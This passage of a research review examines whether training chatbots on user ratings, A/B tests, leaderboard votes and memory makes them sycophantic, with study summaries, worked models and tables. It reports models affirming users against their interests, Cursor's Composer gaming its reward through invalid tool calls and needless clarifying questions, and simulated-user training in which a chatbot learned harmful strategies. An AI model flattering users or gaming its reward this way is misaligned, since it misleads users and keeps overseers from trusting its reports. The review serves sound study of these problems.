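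The strongest version of the argument starts with the definition of sycophancy, which covers validation beyond what a user's interests warrant. Someone has to decide what those interests are, and a company sees only a few messages, while the user knows the rest of their life. A person who lives alone and likes to hear a kind word in the evening may be right that it helps. If most people who enjoy a warm model come to no harm, taking it away from everyone to protect a minority treats competent adults as if they can't judge for themselves. People can also enjoy praise without being fooled by it. The user in the title of Caddy (2026), *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, recognises the flattery and likes it anyway. Caddy describes finding AI's constant praise annoying and then meeting people who love it.

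That user has made a choice that many others haven't. Someone who asks for encouragement and gets it has little to complain about, but someone who asks whether a business plan is sound and is told it is brilliant hasn't chosen flattery, and may not realise they were flattered until they have lost their money. The argument is therefore much stronger for tone than for facts or advice. It also applies only to the person typing. Anderson and colleagues point out that training for the current user's satisfaction leaves out the effects on other people, such as a partner the user is quarrelling with, who never agreed to let a chatbot take sides.

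Anderson and colleagues want models that sometimes say unwelcome things, so they take the charge of paternalism seriously. They propose that users choose a role for the model: a concierge that follows instructions, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could always overrule it. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels also steer people. Defenders of warm models face the same difficulty. Many people never open the settings, so the company has to decide how ChatGPT will treat them, whether the default is flattering or blunt.

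Letting users choose can also serve the company's interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI hopes giving users control over ChatGPT's personality will keep them coming back. Respect for users and the pursuit of return visits could therefore lead OpenAI to build the same product, though that doesn't make the argument for choice wrong.

### Where the views part

The four views differ on six points of fact. The view that blames incentives requires the most to be true, because every link of the loop must hold. OpenAI, by contrast, can accept that people like flattery and that training on their ratings encourages it, provided the company notices and corrects the problem. Yang and colleagues need to show only that most sycophancy comes from other sources, so users' ratings could still add to it.

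Defenders of warm models have the least to lose from the answers to most of these questions. If people do reward flattery, the defenders can reply that people are getting what they want. Evidence that flattery harms the people who choose it, or that those people later regret it, would weaken the defenders' case much more.

| Disputed point | Answer that favours the incentive view | Answer that favours another view |
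|---|---|---|
| Whether people reward flattery | They rate it higher and keep returning for it. | They tire of it and leave, which favours OpenAI's view. If they knowingly choose it and come to no harm, that favours the defenders of warm models. |
| Whether the data reaches training | Companies train models on it or use it to choose between them. | Companies collect it but rarely use it for either purpose, which favours a cause elsewhere in training. |
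| What training on it does | Models flatter more even when accuracy carries substantial weight. | Models flatter more only when a company badly misjudges the weights, which favours OpenAI's view. |
| Where sycophancy starts | Most of it appears when a company trains on what users liked. | Most of it is present earlier, or comes from other AI models, which favours a cause elsewhere in training. |
| Whether it accumulates | Each generation tends to flatter more than the last. | It rises in one release and falls in the next, which favours OpenAI's view. |
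| Whether anything corrects it | Companies act only after a public outcry, and the flattery returns. | Companies find it themselves and keep it low, because users leave if they don't, which favours OpenAI's view. |

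## Whether people reward flattery with approval and return visits

The feedback loop starts only if people reward flattery in a way that a company can record. They may like a flattering answer, say they would use the model again, or actually come back, and one doesn't guarantee the others. Researchers have measured liking and stated intentions in controlled experiments. Data on actual returns is mostly held by companies, which have published little of it.

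### Choosing between two answers

Some of the earliest evidence comes from preference data that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from this data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that crowd workers would prefer an answer, holding the other features equal.

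Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors of which answer won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an even chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and the exact ranking of the features depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The regression predicted the winner in 71.3 per cent of unseen pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

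Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when flattery conflicts with the truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One reply corrected the user, another also explained why the user was wrong, and a third agreed persuasively. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

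When a user stated a misconception, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred agreement over a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation over agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45 per cent of the time. The difference suggests that corrections often score lower because they are curt. Crowd workers, who compared only explained corrections with agreement, also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

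The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool people, but not that people enjoy hearing they are right. The agreeing answer may do better with users judging replies to their own messages.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Personal advice is a better test of whether people like agreement, because the answer concerns them directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

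The researchers first compared 11 models with human judgements. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. Voters had blamed the writer in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed the action in 47 per cent of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

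The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than people do. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The rates for advice and harmful actions also exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user, which left a median of only 885 replies per model on the advice questions. An earlier draft with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the models still endorsed users far more than people did when the excluded replies were counted.

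Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how users react. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a single reply, which either took their side or agreed with Reddit users that they were in the wrong. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

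In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions, assigned at random, to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants then rated the model and themselves on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of taking the user's side rather than disapproving.

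| Rating from 1 to 7 | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

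In the live chat, people said they were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the flattering model, and they also trusted it more. Flattery changed how people judged themselves more than how they judged the model. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval from the model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

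A warm tone made no significant difference to how people rated the answer's quality or to whether they said they would return. People were rewarding the verdict rather than the warmth, which complicates the defence of warm chatbots. Many also did not recognise the verdict as flattery and called the flattering model "objective" and "fair". The 2025 draft found such remarks about as common for the flattering model as for the disapproving one.

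The main weakness is that the comparison group spent eight rounds with a model instructed to find their conduct morally unacceptable, which few people would enjoy. The experiment shows that people prefer endorsement to condemnation, but many might have liked a balanced reply just as much. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often read neutral replies as taking their side. "Dependence" in the title is also a strong word for what they measured, which was trust and answers to a question about future use.

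### When people see through it

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that flattery made people trust a model less. A hundred participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They guessed the answer to each question before they could consult a model, then gave a final answer. They had to consult the model on the first question but not on the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with them.

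Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Carro told half of each group the right answers during the task, to separate dislike of flattery from dislike of being wrong. Among those with the agreeing version who never learned the answers, 16 used it and followed its answers to the end, but 15 of them said its answers weren't reliable or accurate, and 12 blamed its habit of agreeing with them. Continued use can therefore be a poor sign of approval, at least in a paid task lasting under half an hour.

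Carro concludes that people distrust flattery whether or not they can check the answers. The evidence is mixed, because self-reported trust fell significantly only among people who learned the right answers. The flattery was also highly exaggerated. Carro excluded 70 of the 170 participants, some because the model meant to agree with users had malfunctioned and given accurate answers.

The conflict with the *Science* experiments may be due to the type of question. People stop relying on a model that repeats their guesses about Napoleon because it is obviously useless. A model that takes their side in a quarrel may be just as uninformative, but they have no fact to check its answer against.

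Trust also depends on how the model flatters. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) tested 224 people with a model that either kept its position or moved towards the user's, and was either complimentary or neutral in tone. Moving towards the user's position lowered trust when the model was complimentary and raised it when the tone was neutral. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern. Flattery increased people's belief in the model's integrity, but by less when its style was warm. A company that trained away only the compliments could end up with a model that agrees just as readily and is trusted more.

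Outside the laboratory, users have had months to notice flattery and respond to it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the r/ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Some users tested the model for flattery by submitting ideas they knew to be weak, asking the same question with a different slant, or giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and comparing the replies.

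Many of these users wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and one had learned to skim past the compliments. Others switched to a rival such as Grok. Some stopped confiding in chatbots and used them only for practical tasks.

Most of these reactions would not show up in a count of return visits. A person who skims past the praise is still a daily active user, and so is someone who stops asking ChatGPT about their marriage but still uses it for work. Only people who switch or quit would lower the count, so a company could annoy many of its users with flattery and see little change in how many come back.

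Other users valued the validation. Some said it had helped them through trauma or isolation, and one who claimed to work in mental health defended GPT-4o's style as healing. Noshin and colleagues classed about 10 per cent of the discussion as positive about such behaviour and 9.5 per cent as negative. They estimated this by counting words, so a complaint that quotes ChatGPT's "beautiful question" could be counted as positive. People who have given up on ChatGPT are also unlikely to spend much time on a forum about it.

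### Evidence on actual returns

None of these studies tracked whether people came back. The optional questions in Carro's experiment came minutes after the compulsory one, in the same paid session. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about using the adviser for similar questions in future, but someone who sincerely intends to do so may not have another quarrel for months. They also asked immediately after the conversation, when participants' pleasure at being told they were right was fresh.

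The field evidence companies have released is suggestive but indirect. In OpenAI's A/B test, users were more likely to return daily to the HH model. Chai, which runs a chatbot app, has reported better retention from models trained on users' reactions. Many people protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. However, the models in each case also differed in ways other than flattery. Flattery plausibly brings people back, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people like flattering answers.

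### Why engagement can part from welfare

Even good evidence that people return wouldn't show that they benefit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The host treats the empty bowl as proof that the guest wants more, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would remove it.

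Their model splits a user into a thoughtful side, which knows what it wants from a visit, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. They wrote it for feeds of posts and videos, but the replies in a chat can stand in for posts. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a reply to the thoughtful side while it still wants something from the visit.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time.
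- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that the thoughtful side wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a reply hooks the impulsive side, so that the person reads on without deciding to.

The visit first runs for as long as the thoughtful side is interested, which is 1/(1 − *q*) replies on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. It then continues for as long as the impulsive side stays hooked, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) replies on average. These bring no benefit and each costs *W*. So the expected figures for a visit are:

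Length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.8, and that nothing hooks the person's impulsive side. The person then reads five replies on average and gains 2.5. The company can lengthen the visit by making the chatbot useful for longer, which raises *q*, or by adding flattery, which is assumed here to hook people and raise *p*.

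| Version of the chatbot | Average replies per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 4/5, *p* = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Useful for longer (*q* = 5/6, *p* = 0) | 6 | 3.0 |
| Some flattery (*q* = 4/5, *p* = 1/2) | 6 | 1.5 |
| More flattery (*q* = 4/5, *p* = 2/3) | 7 | 0.5 |
| Still more flattery (*q* = 4/5, *p* = 3/4) | 0 | 0 |

The more useful version and the mildly flattering one both produce visits of six replies, so a company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart, although the more useful one is worth twice as much to the user. With still more flattery, a visit would last eight replies and leave the user worse off by 0.5, so the user's thoughtful side decides not to visit. Adding flattery can lengthen visits to at most 7.5 replies, at which point the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can vary only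 how strongly its content hooks people, strengthening the hook steadily raises engagement until the user abruptly quits.

If more compelling replies are also more valuable to users, raising *p* can benefit them up to a point. The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so none of the harm in it comes from greed.

OpenAI relies on return visits more than on session length, and the model partly supports that choice. The thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so a return shows that the person expects to gain something, but not how much. In the example, someone who expects to gain 0.5 and someone who expects to gain 3.0 both come back. A return is also a reliable sign of benefit only if the person judges their visits accurately. Flattery may distort that judgement, as it seems to have done for participants who praised an AI model's fairness after it had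 talked them out of apologising.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers have to measure more than use to find out whether heavy use is good for people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

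Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, the study shows that a chatbot's design can change how long people use it. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. But the engaging voice was designed to be expressive, not to flatter, and speaking can take longer than typing. If anything, the results are a reason not to assume that validation always keeps people talking. The text chatbot validated users' feelings in about 15 per cent of its messages, more often than either voice, yet people spent the least time with it. Because the study required daily use, it could not measure who would have come back by choice.

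The researchers also found that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They adjusted for participants' starting scores, but the correlations still can't show that heavy use caused the harm, since participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues also didn't include a group who went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain it.

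The findings provide even less evidence about flattery, because nobody varied how much ChatGPT flattered people. Heavy users might have received more flattery, or they might have wanted company and found ChatGPT always available.

### A test that would settle it

A company could answer the question by randomly assigning users to versions of a model that are equally accurate and differ only in how readily they endorse the user. One version would endorse people as freely as current models do, one would give a balanced view, and one would be blunt. Without the balanced version, the test would repeat the main weakness of the *Science* experiments. No version would need to be more flattering than the model customers already use.

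The test should run for at least three months, to give people time to tire of praise or grow attached to it. The company would record ratings, ask people whether they meant to return, and track who did, counting personal advice and practical work separately. A few weeks after someone discussed a decision, the company would ask how it had turned out. At the end, it would explain how the versions differed and let people choose one, to see how many knowingly keep the flattering version.

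If users rated the flattering version higher but were no more likely to return, training on thumbs-up clicks would be more dangerous than selecting models by retention. If they were also more likely to return after three months, both methods would favour flattery. Detecting a change of one percentage point in a 50 per cent return rate takes roughly 39,000 people in each group. Academics would struggle to run a test of that size, but it would be a small A/B test for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

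## How records of use get back into training

Records of use can reach the next model by six known routes, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

### Ratings as a reward

Users leave most answers unrated, which is a problem for a company that wants to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company can train a reward model on the rated answers and use it to score the rest, so the tastes of the people who click can shape the answers given to people who never rate anything.

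OpenAI has admitted training on users' reactions in its April 2025 update, and Meta and Chai have published results from doing the same. The admission is good evidence, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. But OpenAI explained itself only after a public failure, so there is no comparable account of the updates that went well.

### Choices between two answers

When a ChatGPT user chooses which of two answers is better, the choice has the same form as a paid rater's ranking, so OpenAI can use it in the standard training process with little conversion.

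Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 (*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*) that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on user signals on a very large scale, and that the model owed much of its popularity to them. ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the model, though, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some employees that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

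This account comes from people involved in the training, and OpenAI's two posts about April 2025 don't name the method. If the account is right, users' choices may help explain why GG was already sycophantic, although users could also have been choosing clearer or better-formatted answers.

The same article describes an early December 2025 memo in which Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues explain that these signals include one-click feedback, rather than professionals' assessments of the answers. They report that this approach had significantly raised daily active users on the company's internal dashboards, and that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects.

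Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources, but reported that Altman hadn't specified exactly which fixes should come first. The memo is evidence of what he wanted seven months after the April update, but not of what engineers then did. "Better use" of the signals could mean giving them more weight or filtering them more carefully.

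### What users do with an answer

A company can also learn from what users do, without asking for their opinions. The most detailed public account comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab feature predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a huge record of which suggestions programmers accept or ignore.

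Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Training requires users' reactions to the current version, so the company releases an update, collects data and is ready for the next training step within two hours. The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

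Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after testing each one automatically for serious faults. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

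Composer also found ways to game the reward. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failures never counted against it. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

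Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is harder to meet when users can't tell whether an answer was good. A programmer usually finds out when code doesn't run, but someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may never know. If a company rewarded a chatbot for avoiding dissatisfied replies from users, agreeing with them would be one of the easiest ways to earn the reward.

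It isn't clear how many chatbot companies train on this kind of behaviour. Jain called Cursor's approach unusual and wrote that most other providers use fixed datasets or paid labellers and release a new model every few months. A fixed dataset can consist of users' earlier choices, so Jain's account doesn't contradict the Journal's report about OpenAI.

### Conversations as training text

Conversations are useful for training even if nobody rates them. A developer can pick out good ones and train a model to imitate the replies, or it can keep only the users' requests, have the new model answer them, and get the scores from another source. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the second method in an experiment at Meta, using 30,823 requests from two public datasets and an AI judge. In this method, users influence what the model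 practises on but not which answers earn a reward.

The table shows what each company's terms allowed it to do with records of use from adults' personal accounts at the end of 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so each product's settings page is a better guide to the current rules.

| Company | Default | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may train on ChatGPT conversations. | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings. |
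| Anthropic | It asked Claude users to choose, with permission already switched on. | Switch off the permission in the privacy settings. |
| Google | It may train on Gemini conversations. | Switch off the saving of Gemini activity. |
| Meta | It may train on conversations with Meta AI. | File an objection in the European Union. Users in the United States had no equivalent setting. |

Anthropic was the last of the four to adopt this approach. It did not generally train on consumers' conversations until August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default.

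The opt-outs also have limits. At OpenAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user had opted out. Opting out of training on conversation text also doesn't necessarily exclude a user from A/B tests or counts of daily active users. Permission to train on a conversation is weak evidence that a company did so, because none of these companies discloses in its terms what share of conversations it trains on or how it uses them.

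### Choosing between finished models

A company can also use an A/B test to choose which model to release, as OpenAI did with HH, without changing any candidate's weights. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), such choices are common because developers typically end up with several versions that are each better at different things, and one strong signal can settle the choice.

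An invented example shows how this can increase flattery. Suppose a company scores sycophancy from 0 to 100, and its current model scores 50. It trains five candidates from that model. Their scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds fall between 48 and 52. The company releases the candidate that users like best, trains five more from it, and repeats.

If users' liking is unrelated to sycophancy, the released model still scores 50 on average. If users always prefer the most sycophantic candidate, the company releases the highest scorer of the five each time. With normally distributed scores, that candidate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the middle, or 2.3 points. For cases in between, a standard formula gives the average rise per release:

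Rise = *r* × *σ* × *k*

Here *r* is the correlation between a candidate's sycophancy and how much users like it, *σ* is the standard deviation of the sycophancy scores, and *k* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group beats the average. *k* is 1.16 for five candidates and 1.87 for twenty. With a modest correlation of 0.3, a standard deviation of 2 and five candidates, the sycophancy score rises by 0.3 × 2 × 1.16, or about 0.7 points per release.

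| Correlation between sycophancy and liking | Average score after five releases, 5 candidates each | Average score after five releases, 20 candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.1 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| 0.3 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| 1 | 61.6 | 68.7 |

A rise of 0.7 points is smaller than the usual difference between two candidates, so a team that compares each release only with the last one could easily miss it. Testing more candidates makes the average rise faster, even though it looks more careful. A noisy test slows the rise, because luck plays a larger part in the choice and *r* is lower.

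The example assumes that each group of candidates is centred on the model released before it. A company that starts again from a new base model may lose the accumulated rise in sycophancy. A company can also prevent the rise by measuring sycophancy and rejecting any candidate that scores higher than the current model.

### Public leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64 per cent of the time. High scores bring publicity. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* quotes the "code red" memo in which OpenAI's chief executive demanded that the company be "at the top of things like LM arena".

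A dispute in April 2025 showed that a company might tailor a model to please LMArena's voters. Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users of the public release noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version.

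LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the Arena version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules and added the public version. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the public version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

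Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. The published descriptions of the Arena version cover the length, formatting and emojis of its responses, but don't establish that it flattered people. Meta released a different model, so its users did not get the version that voters had favoured.

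Singh and colleagues found that the Llama 4 entry was part of a larger pattern in which some companies could test many versions on the Arena and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private Meta models there in the run-up to the launch, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Picking the best score inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because each score includes some luck and the highest is likely to be a lucky one.

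The researchers tested this by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs. The researchers' simulations are less convincing, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

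When a company tests different versions of a model in the Arena and releases the winner, the voters are selecting the model that everyone else will use. If the versions are identical copies, choosing among them changes only the score. Companies can also train on the requests and votes that the Arena supplies. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning material from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks.

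Arena votes somewhat favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to compare 12,759 pairs of answers from the site. The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an indefensible moral claim. Selecting answers by these votes would therefore favour agreement slightly on average, but much more in disputes where the user is in the wrong.

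### Memory changes the answer but not the model

Chatbots can also use records of earlier conversations without being trained on them. ChatGPT can consult past chats, summaries of them and a list of facts about the user before it writes a reply. This can make its answers to that user more flattering without changing the model's weights or its answers to anyone else. Deleting those records should remove the effect.

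*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIT and Penn State, measured this effect with real conversations. The lead author is not the Jain who wrote about Cursor. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot in place of their usual one, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday quarrels adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, in which other users had blamed the writer. Each question ended with words like "Was I wrong?"

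The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile drawn from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate without background and the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
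|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction accompanying the profile, which told the model to personalise its answer, mattered more than the facts about the student. Personal information also can't explain the whole effect, because Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after reading a long string of unrelated, machine-written conversations. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that a model can have a memory without becoming more sycophantic.

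The team also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views accurately. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* warns of less accurate responses, but the study covered advice and political explanations and didn't test factual accuracy.

The increases may be smaller in other settings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found that a matching profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase with a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

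Memory can still influence training indirectly. If it makes an answer more flattering and the user clicks thumbs-up, the company may use that click to train a model that everyone uses. A company that tests its models with memory turned off would also underestimate how much they flatter its regular users.

### What outsiders can't see

The public record shows that these routes exist, but not how much any of them contributes to a given model. The most important missing number is the weight of each reward signal. OpenAI could be training on thumbs-up clicks today with too little weight to matter much, or with enough to outweigh accuracy, and its published statements would fit either case. Publishing the weights would help, but an ablation without the user signals would be more informative.

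Companies also filter the data before they train on it. One company might discard a thumbs-up on an answer that contains a factual error, while another might keep every click. To judge a filter, outsiders would need to know its rules and what share of flattering answers it lets through.

How a company samples ratings matters because some people use chatbots far more than others. Suppose 99 people each rate one answer a day and one heavy user rates 100. If the company samples ratings at random, the heavy user supplies just over half of the data. If it samples users first and then takes one rating from each, that person supplies 1 per cent. A company could disclose which method it uses, and how much of its data comes from its heaviest users, without publishing any conversations.

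A useful disclosure about A/B tests would cover the losing candidates as well as the winner. If a company published how many candidates it tested, how sycophantic each one was and how much users liked it, anyone could estimate the correlation in the worked example. Singh and colleagues similarly want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private models, and to limit how many private models a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A company that considers such details a trade secret could show them to an independent auditor instead.

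## What happens to models trained on user feedback

Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its users could make it friendlier or harmful. Researchers have tested this on simulated users, which let them look for serious harm without exposing anyone to it. Chai and Meta have tested it on real users, but mostly measured how much people liked or used the chatbots.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

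Williams and colleagues ran their simulation in 2024, on models that are now small and dated. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already had safety training. The same model usually played the users, though GPT-4o-mini took over where it wasn't realistic enough. The conversations covered four situations:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing, and likes replies that encourage it.
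- A user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- A user asks whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and has a good time if they do, which can raise their later ratings.
- A user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion, and likes agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, so the chatbot never met the same one twice. Training then ran in rounds:

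1. The current chatbot holds a batch of conversations, usually 160 per environment.
2. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average over the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the user model thinks each one is. If it gives an 8 a 60 per cent chance and a 6 a 40 per cent chance, the reply scores 7.2.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. These labels stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.
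4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the replies in the good conversations more likely and those in the bad ones less likely. KTO can learn from answers rated one at a time.
5. The updated chatbot holds a new batch of conversations, and the process repeats until the ratings stop rising.

The chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training, and its behaviour grew more extreme. Nobody had shown it a harmful strategy. It could only find one through random variation in its own replies, nearly all of which were harmless at the start.

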